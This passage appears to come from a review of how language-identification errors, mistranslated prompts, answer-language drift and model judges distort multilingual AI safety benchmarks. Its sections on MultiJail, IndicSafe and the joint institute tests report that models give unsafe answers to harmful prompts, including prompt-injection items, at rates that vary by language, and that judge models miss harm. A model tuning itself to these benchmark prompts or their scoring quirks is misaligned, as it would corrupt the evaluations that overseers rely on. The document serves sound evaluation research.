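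Identification is also less accurate on short text in larger languages. Widdows and Brew (2021), in *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier*, cut Wikipedia text in 22 languages into pieces of about 256, 64 and 16 characters. The average F1 of FT176, the older fastText program, fell from 91.4 to 89.9 and then to 84.6. The F1 of their own tool fell from 93.1 to 87.1. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) tested a simple classifier based on letter frequencies on six well-resourced languages. It correctly identified 84% of texts under 50 characters, 95.6% of those between 50 and 150, and all of the longer ones.

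Widdows and Brew tested their tool on real customer-service chats at LivePerson, the company where they worked. In samples of 50,000 conversations, the tool gave 12% to 14% of messages a different label from the conversation as a whole. Some of these labels were mistakes. The tool labelled the Portuguese greeting "Bom dia" as Indonesian because "dia" is a common Indonesian pronoun. Its vocabulary also came from Wikipedia, where "yes" and "thanks" are rare. Other messages had no single right answer. "No" is a reply in English, Spanish and Italian, and only the question before it shows which language the customer is using. Widdows and Brew concluded that developers gain more from finding longer or more informative input than from improving the classifier.

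Length is hard to separate from style because short texts also tend to be informal or simple. *LIMIT* (2023) reports that sentences from children's stories in Gujarati, Amharic, Bengali and Mandarin are much harder to identify than FLORES-200 sentences. It attributes this to the length of the story sentences, but their vocabulary is also different.

Style matters most for languages in which a tool was trained on only one kind of text. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of GlotLID and tested it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not in the training data. Its F1 was 0.91 for 330 high-resource languages and 0.74 for 30 low-resource ones, many of which have little training text except the Bible. They raised the low-resource score to 0.77 by adding a training step that pulls the vectors of texts in the same language together and pushes those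 of different languages apart. The declaration is formal, carefully translated prose, so a chat message in one of these low-resource languages would probably be even harder to identify.

### Sentences that belong to two languages

*Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. The sentence contains no evidence of which language the writer was using, so if the writer was Slovak, a tool's Czech label is not a misreading of the text.

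Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, built a test from such sentences. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words of each language and searched for sentences made up only of words on both lists. They then used a statistical model of each language to rank the sentences by how natural they were in both. Native speakers or advanced students judged the top 1,200. For Czech and Slovak, 655 sentences were valid in both languages, averaging about six words. The table shows how four tools divided them, in percent. OpenLID is an earlier version of the tool that Fedorova and colleagues improved.

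| Tool | Czech | Slovak | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GlotLID | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| CLD3 | 71 | 21 | 8 |
| fastText | 38 | 62 | 0 |

(The paper's prose puts GlotLID above 90% for Czech too, but its table gives 83%.)

An evaluator who used OpenLID to filter Slovak responses would discard nine out of ten sentences like these, although all of them are good Slovak. With fastText, the evaluator would discard about four in ten. The bias is stronger for Portuguese and Galician. GlotLID labelled 97% of the shared sentences Portuguese and 2% Galician, while OpenLID split them 68% to 31%. The tools usually choose the larger language, but fastText chose Slovak more often, so an evaluator can't correct for the bias without testing the tool.

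The tools also made real errors. On sentences whose words all exist in two languages but which are valid in only one of them, GlotLID's F1 was 0.95 for Czech, 0.90 for Danish and 0.88 for Norwegian, though all three languages have plenty of training text.

CHALIS does not show how often ambiguous sentences occur, because Tichý and Libovický searched for them specifically. It also covers only four pairs of European languages, and such ambiguity is probably at least as common among Bantu languages or varieties of Arabic.

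### Unexpected scripts and spellings

Another part of CHALIS changes the spelling of ordinary sentences, about 15 words long, that the tools had identified almost perfectly. Tichý and Libovický used a program to rewrite Bulgarian, Macedonian, Russian and Serbian in Latin letters. GlotLID, OpenLID and fastText scored an F1 of zero on all four languages. CLD3 scored 0.76 for Russian and 0.68 for Bulgarian but failed on the other two. All four tools scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script, the kind of text that had filled web corpora labelled Uyghur.

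Smaller changes lowered scores less. Most tools stayed above 0.80 when the program removed the accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese, and all stayed above 0.70 on English with digits in place of some letters, as in "n00b". But adding a space after every letter reduced three tools' scores to zero and fastText's to 0.12, because it breaks up every character string the tools rely on.

These results come from text converted with one fixed set of rules per language, whereas real users' spelling varies, which may make real text harder to identify. A tool trained on text converted with the same rules can also score better than it would on real text. Radoła and colleagues tested a system built on GlotLID on Hindi in Latin letters, and it returned Hindi as the only language for 37% of the texts. This rose to 99% after they added Hindi that a program had converted to Latin letters to the training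 data. But a program had also converted part of the test set, and the team acknowledges that such regular spelling made the task easier.

### Lines from the web

For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for the kind of text that corpus builders sort. They took pages from Common Crawl and MADLAD-400 and asked more than 80 volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, to highlight the parts in a language they spoke. The resulting dataset has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. Only 13% of lines had more than one annotator, and their annotators disagreed about 2% of the time, excluding stray English website text such as "Related Articles". More than half of the disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

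The team ran eight LID tools on CommonLID and on five older test sets. GlotLID's average F1 on the languages it covers was 96.5 on FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200, and 68.6 on the web lines. CLD2, an older Google program, scored highest on the web lines, with 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the languages, compared with GlotLID's 96.

The fall of 28 points cannot all be attributed to messy text, because the two sets cover different languages and CommonLID has very little text in some of them. Four languages have a single line each, and about 30 have fewer than 100. If a tool correctly labels the only line in a language but also gives that label to nine of the other 373,229 lines, its F1 for that language is 18. A macro-average counts that score as heavily as the score for Uzbek, which has 43,189 lines.

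Results depend on which languages are tested. In a later test, *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared a new tool with GlotLID on the 58 CommonLID languages that both cover. GlotLID's average F1 was 83.5, and it labelled 94.6% of all lines correctly. The new tool did slightly better, at 85.8 and 96.8%. So GlotLID is fairly reliable on web lines in the larger languages, and most of its failures are in the smaller ones.

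In other ways, CommonLID overstates the tools' accuracy. Having people search random web pages for rare languages would have taken far too long, so the team used three LID tools, including GlotLID, to pick candidate pages. The MADLAD-400 pages had also been through a LID tool. The test therefore excludes any text that all of these tools miss. The team also removed lines of fewer than 10 characters, because many had several labels and identifying them was not a meaningful task. The remaining lines average 215 characters, much longer than a typical one-line reply.

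The team used the LID tool langid.py to clean stray English lines from the data, but had to exempt five languages, including Shona and Nigerian Pidgin, because it misclassified too many of their lines as English.

### Language models as identifiers

Some safety evaluators check the language of a text with a language model instead of a LID tool. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GlotLID with four OpenAI models, giving the models no worked examples. The table shows the average F1 for GlotLID and for two of the models on about 15,000 texts from all six test sets combined.

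| Languages | GlotLID | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,351 languages | 90.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| African languages | 90.6 | 66.6 | 57.3 |
| 76 widely supported languages | 93.5 | 91.8 | 89.0 |

GPT-5 nearly matches GlotLID on the widely supported languages but scores 24 points lower on African ones. Its false positive rate on the African group was 0.29%, about six times GlotLID's 0.05%, and when a language is rare, even a small rate can produce many wrong labels relative to correct ones. The comparison somewhat favours GlotLID, because much of the combined test is Bible text, which is also GlotLID's main training material for small languages. The test has 15,000 texts for 1,351 languages, or about eleven per language, which is enough to estimate average performance but too few to judge performance on any one language.

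Language models have quickly become better at identifying languages. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues in which ChatGPT had an F1 near zero on more than half of 670 languages. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may have improved further. GPT-5.6 Sol, the grader in *AfriGuard*, also had an easier task than naming one language out of 1,351, because it only had to check for the expected one. GPT-5's scores are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol did in Shona, and only a check by Shona readers could establish that.

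### Tweets, and languages a tool does not know

In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight tools on five kinds of text and concluded that accuracy falls sharply on noisy and informal input. They scored each tool on all the languages in a test set, and again on only the languages that tool supports. The two sets of scores, shown below for GlotLID, lead to a more specific conclusion.

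| Test set | Kind of text | F1, all languages | F1, supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | Translated formal prose | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Bloom | Children's stories | 90.3 | 95.4 |
| Common Voice | Sentences for reading aloud | 69.3 | 90.9 |
| SMOL | Translations into low-resource languages | 64.6 | 87.1 |
| TweetLID | Tweets | 71.8 | 71.8 |

GlotLID scores 29 points lower on SMOL than on FLORES across all languages, but 9 points lower on the languages it supports. About 20 of the 29 points therefore come from unsupported languages. Professional translators wrote SMOL, so its text is not informal. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own test on SMOL sentences, where leaving out unsupported languages raised GlotLID's score from 74.7 to 91.4.

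GlotLID supports all six languages in the tweets, which are fairly well resourced, but it still scores 24 points lower on the tweets than on FLORES. The best tool on the tweets was langid.py, a program from 2012, with 77.4. Informal writing seems to be the main difficulty here, though six languages are a small sample. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an F1 of 85.8 for GlotLID across 62 languages on a separate collection of social media posts.

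An evaluator can check in a minute whether a language is on a tool's list of supported languages. Measuring the tool's accuracy on informal text in a supported language is harder, because few low-resource languages have a labelled collection of chat messages to test on.

### Code-switching

Most LID tools return one label, so they miss at least one language in a sentence that mixes two. Ojo and colleagues took each tool's two most probable languages for mixed sentences in ten language pairs, such as English with Hindi, Tamil or Indonesian. The best result was for OpenLID, which identified both languages in 16% of Basque–Spanish sentences. GlotLID identified both in 10% of English–Indonesian sentences and in none of the English–Hindi ones. The tools often identified only one of the two languages, usually the dominant one.

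The second most probable language is a poor guide to mixed text because it is often related to the first. A program that must name two languages for a sentence entirely in English will often label it English and Dutch.

MaskLID (Kargaran et al., 2024) identifies the languages in a mixed sentence in rounds. It labels the whole sentence, removes every word that could plausibly belong to that language, and labels what is left. Given a Turkish sentence with some English in it, it first labels the sentence Turkish, then removes the Turkish words and labels the rest English. But the method relies on classifying single words, where GlotLID is weakest. If it removes too many words in the first round, too little text is left to identify the other language.

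Radoła and colleagues replaced the rounds with a single calculation. Each word has a score for each language, and the program looks for the assignment of words to languages that maximises

(sum of the chosen word scores, divided by the number of words) − *P* × (number of languages used)

where each word can have at most one language. The full version also gives the sentence's main language more weight than the second. The penalty *P* stops the program from adding a language to account for one odd word.

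On eight pairs of languages, this program together with the better word-level tool named exactly the right languages in 54% of mixed sentences, up from 29% for MaskLID with GlotLID. Accuracy rose from 61% to 81% for Turkish–German, from 16% to 37% for Wolof–French, and from 3% to 38% for Nepali–English. Single-language sentences can now wrongly receive two labels, but 88% were labelled correctly, up from 80%. The balance between accuracy on mixed and single-language sentences depends on the settings. With no penalty, the program got 67% of mixed sentences right but only 4% of single-language ones, because it nearly always named two languages. The team left out texts under 20 characters, and still names very short, noisy social media posts as the hardest remaining case.

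Hong and colleagues trained a neural network, MixLID, to label every word in context. On one collection of mixed text, it labelled 93% of words correctly, against 34% for MaskLID and 72% for the best competitor. Its training data included examples from the same collection, which may explain part of this lead. On a collection outside its training data, it scored 94.5%, against 85.6% for the same competitor. However, 13 of the 14 tests involved English, the other was Turkish–German, and none included an African language. MixLID has 111 labels, so it cannot identify most of the world's languages.

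### Why text alone may not settle the label

*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* offers an explanation for many of these failures that has little to do with the quality of the tools. In it, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have posed the problem badly by asking a program to choose among all languages from the text alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is in a given language is proportional to the product of two quantities:

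P(text | language) × P(language)

The term on the left, the likelihood, is how probable the text would be if the writer were using that language. The other term, the prior, is the probability of meeting that language before looking at the text. A program can learn the likelihood from examples, but the prior depends on where the text came from.

Dent and colleagues give an example with English and a rare language. English has a prior of 0.40, roughly its share of the web, and the rare language has a prior of one in a million. The text fits the rare language much better, with a likelihood of 10⁻² against 10⁻⁴ for English. The products are:

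- English: 10⁻⁴ × 0.40 = 4 × 10⁻⁵
- rare language: 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸

With these priors, English is 4,000 times more probable than the rare language, although the text is a hundred times more likely in the rare language. A program that uses them will almost never identify the rare language, and its overall accuracy will hardly suffer.

Many tools avoid this by treating all languages as equally likely in advance, as Meister and colleagues do explicitly in theirs. With equal priors, the rare language in the example is favoured by 100 to 1. But ignoring how rare a language is leads to the many false positives seen in web corpora.

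Neither prior suits a chat group where, say, a fifth of the messages are in the rare language and the rest are in English. The products of prior and likelihood are then 0.002 for the rare language and 0.00008 for English, which makes the rare language 25 times as likely. With these likelihoods and only two candidates, the rare language is the better answer wherever it makes up more than about 1% of the text, so the best label for the same words can depend on where they appear.

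Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers, but no leading LID tool includes it, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. In online groups dedicated to reviving the language, nearly every message is in Creole or English. Platforms' automatic translation often misidentifies the Creole as French and produces nonsense. When Dent and colleagues typed a Creole sentence into Google Translate, it labelled the sentence as Bambara, a language of Mali. They could change the label to French or Haitian Creole, but not to Louisiana Creole.

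Some older tools, such as CLD2, could use contextual hints, including the expected languages, the web address and the page's own language tags. Newer ones such as fastText and CLD3 have no easy way to take such hints, and restricting them to a few candidate languages can make their output unstable. Developers have little reason to change this because test sets leave out context. The people who build them split documents into separate sentences and remove the source, since a detail such as "from a Saint Lucian Bible" would give away the answer.

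This position paper supports its case with examples and does not test how much context improves accuracy. However, its mathematics is standard, and the LivePerson conversations support the same conclusion. The tool Meister and colleagues built also suggests that adding a missing local language need not take much work. A developer can add a language without retraining the tool for the others, and in one test it reached 89% accuracy with only 25 labelled examples per language.

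An evaluator who sends a prompt in Shona has good reason to expect an answer in Shona or English, and a tool limited to those two languages will rarely confuse them. But the same tool would label an answer in Kinyarwanda as Shona, as CLD3 did with web pages. A Shona label is therefore weaker evidence the more strongly the evaluator assumes that the answer is in the requested language.

### A one-line refusal

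None of these test sets consists of chatbot refusals, so error rates for refusals in low-resource languages have to be inferred. For example, the Zulu refusal *Angikwazi ukukusiza* ("I can't help you") has 19 characters. The closest measured case is the South African test, where the tools recognised between 81% and 89% of Zulu texts of about 15 characters. Those tools chose from eleven languages and had trained on similar text, whereas GlotLID chooses from about 2,000 and has learned many smaller languages mainly from scripture. For short refusals in such languages, an error rate of 10% to 20% would not be surprising, and it could well be higher.

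An average error rate may also be misleading for refusals. Models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, and a LID tool gives the same text the same label every time. If the tool labels a model's usual Zulu refusal as Ndebele, it will mislabel every response that consists of that phrase. It might correctly label all the refusals of another model that uses a slightly different phrase. The tool would then create an apparent difference between two models that behave the same way.

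The errors are also unlikely to affect safe and unsafe answers equally. A harmful answer with detailed instructions may run to several hundred words, which is enough text for a tool that supports the language to identify it. A refusal can be too short to label with confidence, or so short that the evaluator's filter removes it. The *Minionese* rule of dropping responses under 20 characters would have removed the refusal *Angikwazi ukukusiza*. A filter that removes refusals more often than harmful answers makes a model look less safe than it is.

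Stock refusals repeat, so a set of several hundred responses may contain only a few dozen different refusals. A proficient reader could check them all in a few minutes.

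## Safety tests that translate the same prompts into many languages

In most multilingual safety tests, as in *Minionese*, researchers translate one list of harmful English requests into several languages and grade the model's answers to each version. Because every language gets the same requests, a difference in the unsafe-response rate between languages should reflect the model's safeguards rather than the topics of the requests.

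These tests take their language labels from the translation request, not from a language identification tool, so the error that filled the "Shona" web corpus with Kinyarwanda can't enter them in the same way. Errors can still enter indirectly, because a translator may write a neighbouring variety or change the meaning, the model may answer in a language nobody asked for, and the judge may misread the answer.

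### What the tests found

AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with human graders in every language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, copyright and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Some languages got only part of the set, with about 150 prompts for Cantonese and 248 for Farsi.

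The graders accepted an answer if it was relevant and did not enable harm. In every language they accepted more than 80% of one model's answers and more than 60% of the other's, with averages of 85.1% and 73.7%. The institutes conclude that safeguards lag slightly outside English, with every language within about 10 to 15% of the English result. That margin is wide enough to include a model that gives unacceptable answers to 10% of the prompts in English and to twice as many, 20%, in another language.

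Averages over topics also hid differences. The average French and English results were only about one point apart, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private individuals and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. In Japan's own run of the injection prompts, one model failed on 63.7% in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The institutes finished testing around February 2025 and based the results on a single run per language, so the details of what went wrong are more useful than the rates, which are a poor guide to current models.

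*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts, a quarter of them harmless, on caste, religion, politics, health and similar topics. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. It labelled 18.7% unsafe overall, from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen1.5, a small older model. Hindi and Marathi had more safe answers than Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where more answers were ambiguous or refusals.

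In the study, a model's answers to a prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri take this to mean that changing the language changes the safety judgement in nearly 90% of cases, which overstates the problem because a single differing label among the 12 counts as a mismatch. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label for its prompt, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²). Mistakes by the judge also lower the figure. If it mislabelled one answer in ten at random, a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels for only 28% of prompts. A refusal in Tamil and a harmless answer in Hindi also count as a mismatch, although both are safe. On a looser measure of consistency, the ten models scored between 58% and 85%.

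The third large test contradicts the usual expectation that models are least safe in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used MultiJail, an existing set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They ran 16 models at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

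The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. But 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek, gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. The Grok models' unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent. Of the 16 distinct models, six did worst in English. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, a separate set of prompts that its builders translated with Google Translate.

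MultiJail, like Aziz and colleagues, classifies languages as low-resource by their share of Common Crawl, which is measured with a language identification (LID) tool. An error by the tool could move a language from one group's average to another's, but it can't change the result for any one language, because the grouping doesn't affect the prompts or the answers.

### Prompts that changed in translation

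In the joint exercise, Canada's institute wanted prompts in Cantonese as people write it in Hong Kong, in traditional characters, but Microsoft's Bing Translator often produced Mandarin or mixed in the simplified characters of mainland China. A native speaker had to rewrite much of the output. Cantonese has over 85 million speakers, and Vij and colleagues note that any of them can easily tell the two written languages apart. But an evaluator who knew neither would have ended up with a "Cantonese" test that was partly in Mandarin.

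Other prompts stayed in the right language but changed in meaning. One English prompt asked the model to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. The Farsi prompts were written in a formal style, although people often chat in a substantially different, informal one. Some of the prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so a mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

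Translation by native speakers makes a wrong label unlikely but does not remove errors of meaning. For IndicSafe, reviewers checked 720 of the 6,000 translated prompts and replaced 28, or 3.9%. If the remaining 5,280 had the same error rate, about 200 flawed prompts stayed in the test. The rate ranged from one in 60 for Gujarati to five in 60 for Tamil, but the samples are too small to show which translations were worse.

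MultiJail's translations also come from native speakers, according to its builders. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers reread all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. These reviewers found notable problems in 11% and rated 40 prompts as poor or unintelligible. The lowest grade on their scale included text in the wrong language, so at most those 40 prompts, about 4%, can have had a wrong label. Nobody repeated the check for Swahili and Javanese, for which suitable translators are probably harder to find.

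### Separating a bad translation from a weak safeguard

A high unsafe-response rate in Bengali could mean that the model is less careful in Bengali, that Bengali prompts in general are harder for models to handle safely, or that a few prompts changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with item response theory. Psychologists developed this method for exams, where they need to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and a safe response is a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

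P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- *θ*, the model's general level of safety, and *δ*, an adjustment for how it does in this language
- *β*, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- *γ*, extra difficulty shared by all prompts in this language
- *τ*, extra difficulty found only in this prompt in this language
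- *α*, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For example, take a model with *θ* = 2 and a prompt with *β* = 0 and *α* = 1. In English the other terms are zero by definition, and the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. In a language with *γ* = 0.5, that chance falls to 82%. If this prompt also has *τ* = 1.5, it falls to 50%.

The answers alone can't determine all of these numbers, because adding 1 to *γ* and subtracting 1 from every *τ* in the same language would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of *τ* are near zero and that a few may be large. Unsuitable anchors would distort the results. In simulations resembling the real data, between 3% and 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable,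 depending on how many prompts behaved differently across languages.

They then compared *τ* with the quality of each translation. If bad translations caused the gaps, worse translations should have had higher *τ*, and they did, but only slightly. With automatic quality scores, the rank correlation was about −0.10. Squaring that gives 0.01, hence the finding that translation quality explains about 1% of the variance in *τ*. With the native speakers' ratings, the correlation was −0.01, which is practically zero.

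A correlation can be weak across hundreds of prompts even when a few are seriously mistranslated. Among the natively rated prompts with the 50 most extreme values of *τ*, six were severe mistranslations, compared with two expected by chance. The six came from only four English prompts. One is about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but its Bengali translation is about how to warm a car up. Another mentions illegal drugs, which were translated as medicine. A prompt about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it when translated into Chinese.

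The models gave unsafe responses to the Bengali car prompt 57% of the time, even though warming up a car is harmless. Some models may have guessed the original meaning from the mention of the alarm, or the judge may have marked harmless answers as harmful. Either way, the error makes the models look less safe in Bengali than they are. The prompt also had a high *τ* in Swahili, Thai, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. The English slang may be unusually easy for models to recognise as referring to theft, which would make any translation look worse by comparison.

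Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had extreme *τ* values despite perfect translations, and found a cultural mismatch in 12. One asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

The 1% figure does not show that language labels are unimportant, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlations within each language. The correlations measure, for example, whether the worse Bengali translations did worse than the better ones. If every "Javanese" prompt had been in Indonesian, the shared term *γ* would have absorbed most of the effect, and *τ* would hardly have changed. The method is good at finding individual bad prompts, but it can't detect when all of a language's prompts are wrong in the same way.

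Comparing the models gives better evidence that translation is not the main cause of the gaps. All the models answered the same translated prompts, yet the Grok models were least safe in English and many of the GPT models were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Flawed translations could affect some models more than others, but they are unlikely to explain gaps in opposite directions.

### A study that tested translation as the cause

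Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They used harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. For each prompt, they compared the model's answer with that of a copy they had modified to remove its ability to refuse. The "safety cost" is how often a judge, GPT-5-mini, found the copy's answer more helpful. This measure differs from the unsafe-response rate, but bad translations could distort both in the same way.

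GPT-4o translated 300 prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. For three of the four models tested, the safety cost was generally higher in these languages than in English. To check whether the translations were responsible, Yoon and colleagues scored them automatically and had native speakers rate 50 prompts each in Korean and Chinese. The native speakers gave the translations in both languages nearly 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

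The automatic translation scores differed by only 0.06 between the best and worst languages. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is too little to explain the gaps in safety cost, but the two scales are not comparable, so the size of the difference proves little. The order of the languages on each measure is more convincing evidence. The table compares the translation scores with the gaps in a sample of 450 comparisons per language, averaged over three models.

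| Language | Automatic translation score | Extra safety cost compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.83 | 12.7 points |
| Thai | 0.79 | 9.6 points |
| Chinese | 0.77 | 4.2 points |

The gap was largest for Korean and smallest for Chinese, the opposite of what would be expected if poor translation had caused it.

The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, had its highest safety cost in English, at 57%, compared with an average of 48% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. As with MultiJail, the same translations produced opposite results in different models. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to its safety training, which seems to have less effect outside English.

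To test the judge, they also translated the models' answers back into English and had GPT-5-mini grade them again. The average result changed by less than one point, which is good evidence that the judge was not simply worse at reading Korean or Thai. This check doesn't test the prompts or whether the answers were in the right language, because a Mandarin answer to a Thai prompt would also be translated into English.

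Together these checks make translation an unlikely explanation for the Korean and Chinese results. The evidence is weaker for Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, because no native speaker rated those prompts. All five languages also have far more text online than Shona or Oromo, so the study can't show that GPT-4o translates as well into those two.

### Answers in another language

A model may answer a correctly labelled prompt in a different language. In the joint exercise, one model answered the Cantonese prompts entirely in English 50% of the time, entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, and in a mix of Cantonese and Mandarin 7% of the time. The second model answered entirely in English 3% of the time, entirely in Mandarin 43% of the time, and in a mix of the two Chinese languages 42% of the time. At most about 1% of the first model's answers and 12% of the second's were wholly in Cantonese.

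The Canadian annotator found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers. But the models wrote very little Cantonese, so the test provides almost no evidence of how safe their Cantonese answers are. The sample was also small. With about 150 prompts, the gap for one model is uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

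Cantonese was an extreme case but not the only one. One model gave more than 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English, and one gave 35% of its answers to Farsi prompts in English. Answers to Malay prompts drifted into Indonesian, English and occasionally Japanese. Only English and French had no mixed-language answers.

"Safe in Telugu" can mean either that people who write to the model in Telugu don't get harmful answers or that the Telugu text the model produces is not harmful. A translated test measures the first. A detailed harmful answer in English still counts as a failure, because the user may read English or can translate it. To measure the second, an evaluator has to exclude answers in other languages and count how many are left.

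Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, show how much the language of the answer can matter. Their test has 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Language models wrote the prompts directly in each language, and the team used a fastText LID tool to remove any prompts in the wrong language. LID errors therefore directly affect which prompts are in the test, and such a filter may discard good prompts, as the Czech and Slovak sentences in CHALIS suggest.

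The team took two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose ability to refuse had been removed and trained them to refuse again, using only English examples. Afterwards, the smaller model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the Slovenian prompts and the larger one to 20%. The smaller model had probably learned to refuse in English, whatever the language of the prompt. The share of its answers in the language of the prompt had dropped by nearly 40% for Slovenian, while the larger model kept answering in Slovenian almost every time. The unsafe-answer rates alone would suggest that the safety training carried over to Slovenian much better in the smaller model.

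OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to no more than 2% of the prompts in any language, and nearly always replied with the same English sentence saying it was sorry but couldn't help. Judged by that rate alone, it performs almost equally well in all 12 languages. But a Latvian speaker who doesn't read English would get no explanation and might not know that the model had refused. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should report the language of the answers along with the rate of harmful answers.

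Zhang and colleagues came close to checking this. They tested whether the Grok models seemed safer in low-resource languages only because they had not understood the prompts. GPT-4.1-mini classified each answer as "genuine" or "incomprehension", and the incomprehension rate was about 2% overall and 4% for Javanese. Removing those answers hardly changed the safety results, and English remained the least safe. But GPT-4.1-mini was told to count any answer that engaged with the request as genuine, even if it was in the wrong language. The check makes incomprehension an unlikely explanation but does not show how many of the "Javanese" answers were in Javanese.

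### How well models judge other languages

The published rates in the joint exercise are based on human grading. The institutes also had a language model grade the answers, to see whether it could replace the human graders. It disagreed with them in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean.

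Japan's institute published its counts for 400 prompts, which show the direction of the errors.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human graders | 81 (20%) | 30 (8%) |
| Unacceptable according to the model judge | 41 (10%) | 11 (3%) |

The human graders agreed with all of the judge's rejections, but the judge missed about half of the bad answers from one model and nearly two-thirds from the other. If the judge had been accurate in English, using it alone would have made Japanese look much safer relative to English than it was. The graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which probably raised their agreement with it.

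It is less clear that the judge had trouble with Japanese itself. The judge and the graders usually disagreed over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details anyway, and the judge misgraded such answers in English too. In the prompt set behind these counts, 62% of some models' answers to Japanese prompts were in English. The Japanese graders may also have been stricter than others, since a different team graded each language. The institutes attribute more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages to the answers themselves, so the graders could account for up to a fifth.

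The errors in Farsi have more to do with the language. The judge detected a refusal only if it came at the beginning of the answer. Farsi refusals tended to start with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would be impolite, so the judge missed many of them. The *Minionese* rule counts every answer except a refusal as unsafe, so a judge with this weakness would make a model look less safe in Farsi than in English, the opposite of the error in Japanese.

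The other tests use model judges to produce their published rates and check the judges on samples. For IndicSafe, bilingual annotators graded 3,000 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human annotators was similar, at 0.67, so the labels may be hard for anyone to apply consistently. In a separate review of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had missed harm in about 8%. They mention lower-resource languages as a particular problem, and missed harm would make those languages look safer than they are.

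Zhang and colleagues report higher agreement for GPT-5.2, with a kappa of about 0.8 on 300 answers, only 30 per language. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the graders used Google Translate for the other languages. Agreement averaged 0.75 in the three languages with native readers and 0.91 in the six with translated answers. The samples are too small to be sure the difference is real, but agreement on translated text is weak evidence either way, because Google Translate can turn clumsy Swahili, or text that is not quite Swahili, into fluent English.

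Zhang and colleagues compared three judge models from different companies. The judges disagreed most often in Javanese, on 16% of answers, and least often in Italian, on 7%. One Grok model's unsafe-response rate was 33% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, almost 4 points higher than with GPT-5.2. A parity claim with a 5-point margin could therefore depend on which judge the evaluator picked.

### What developers and researchers say about language

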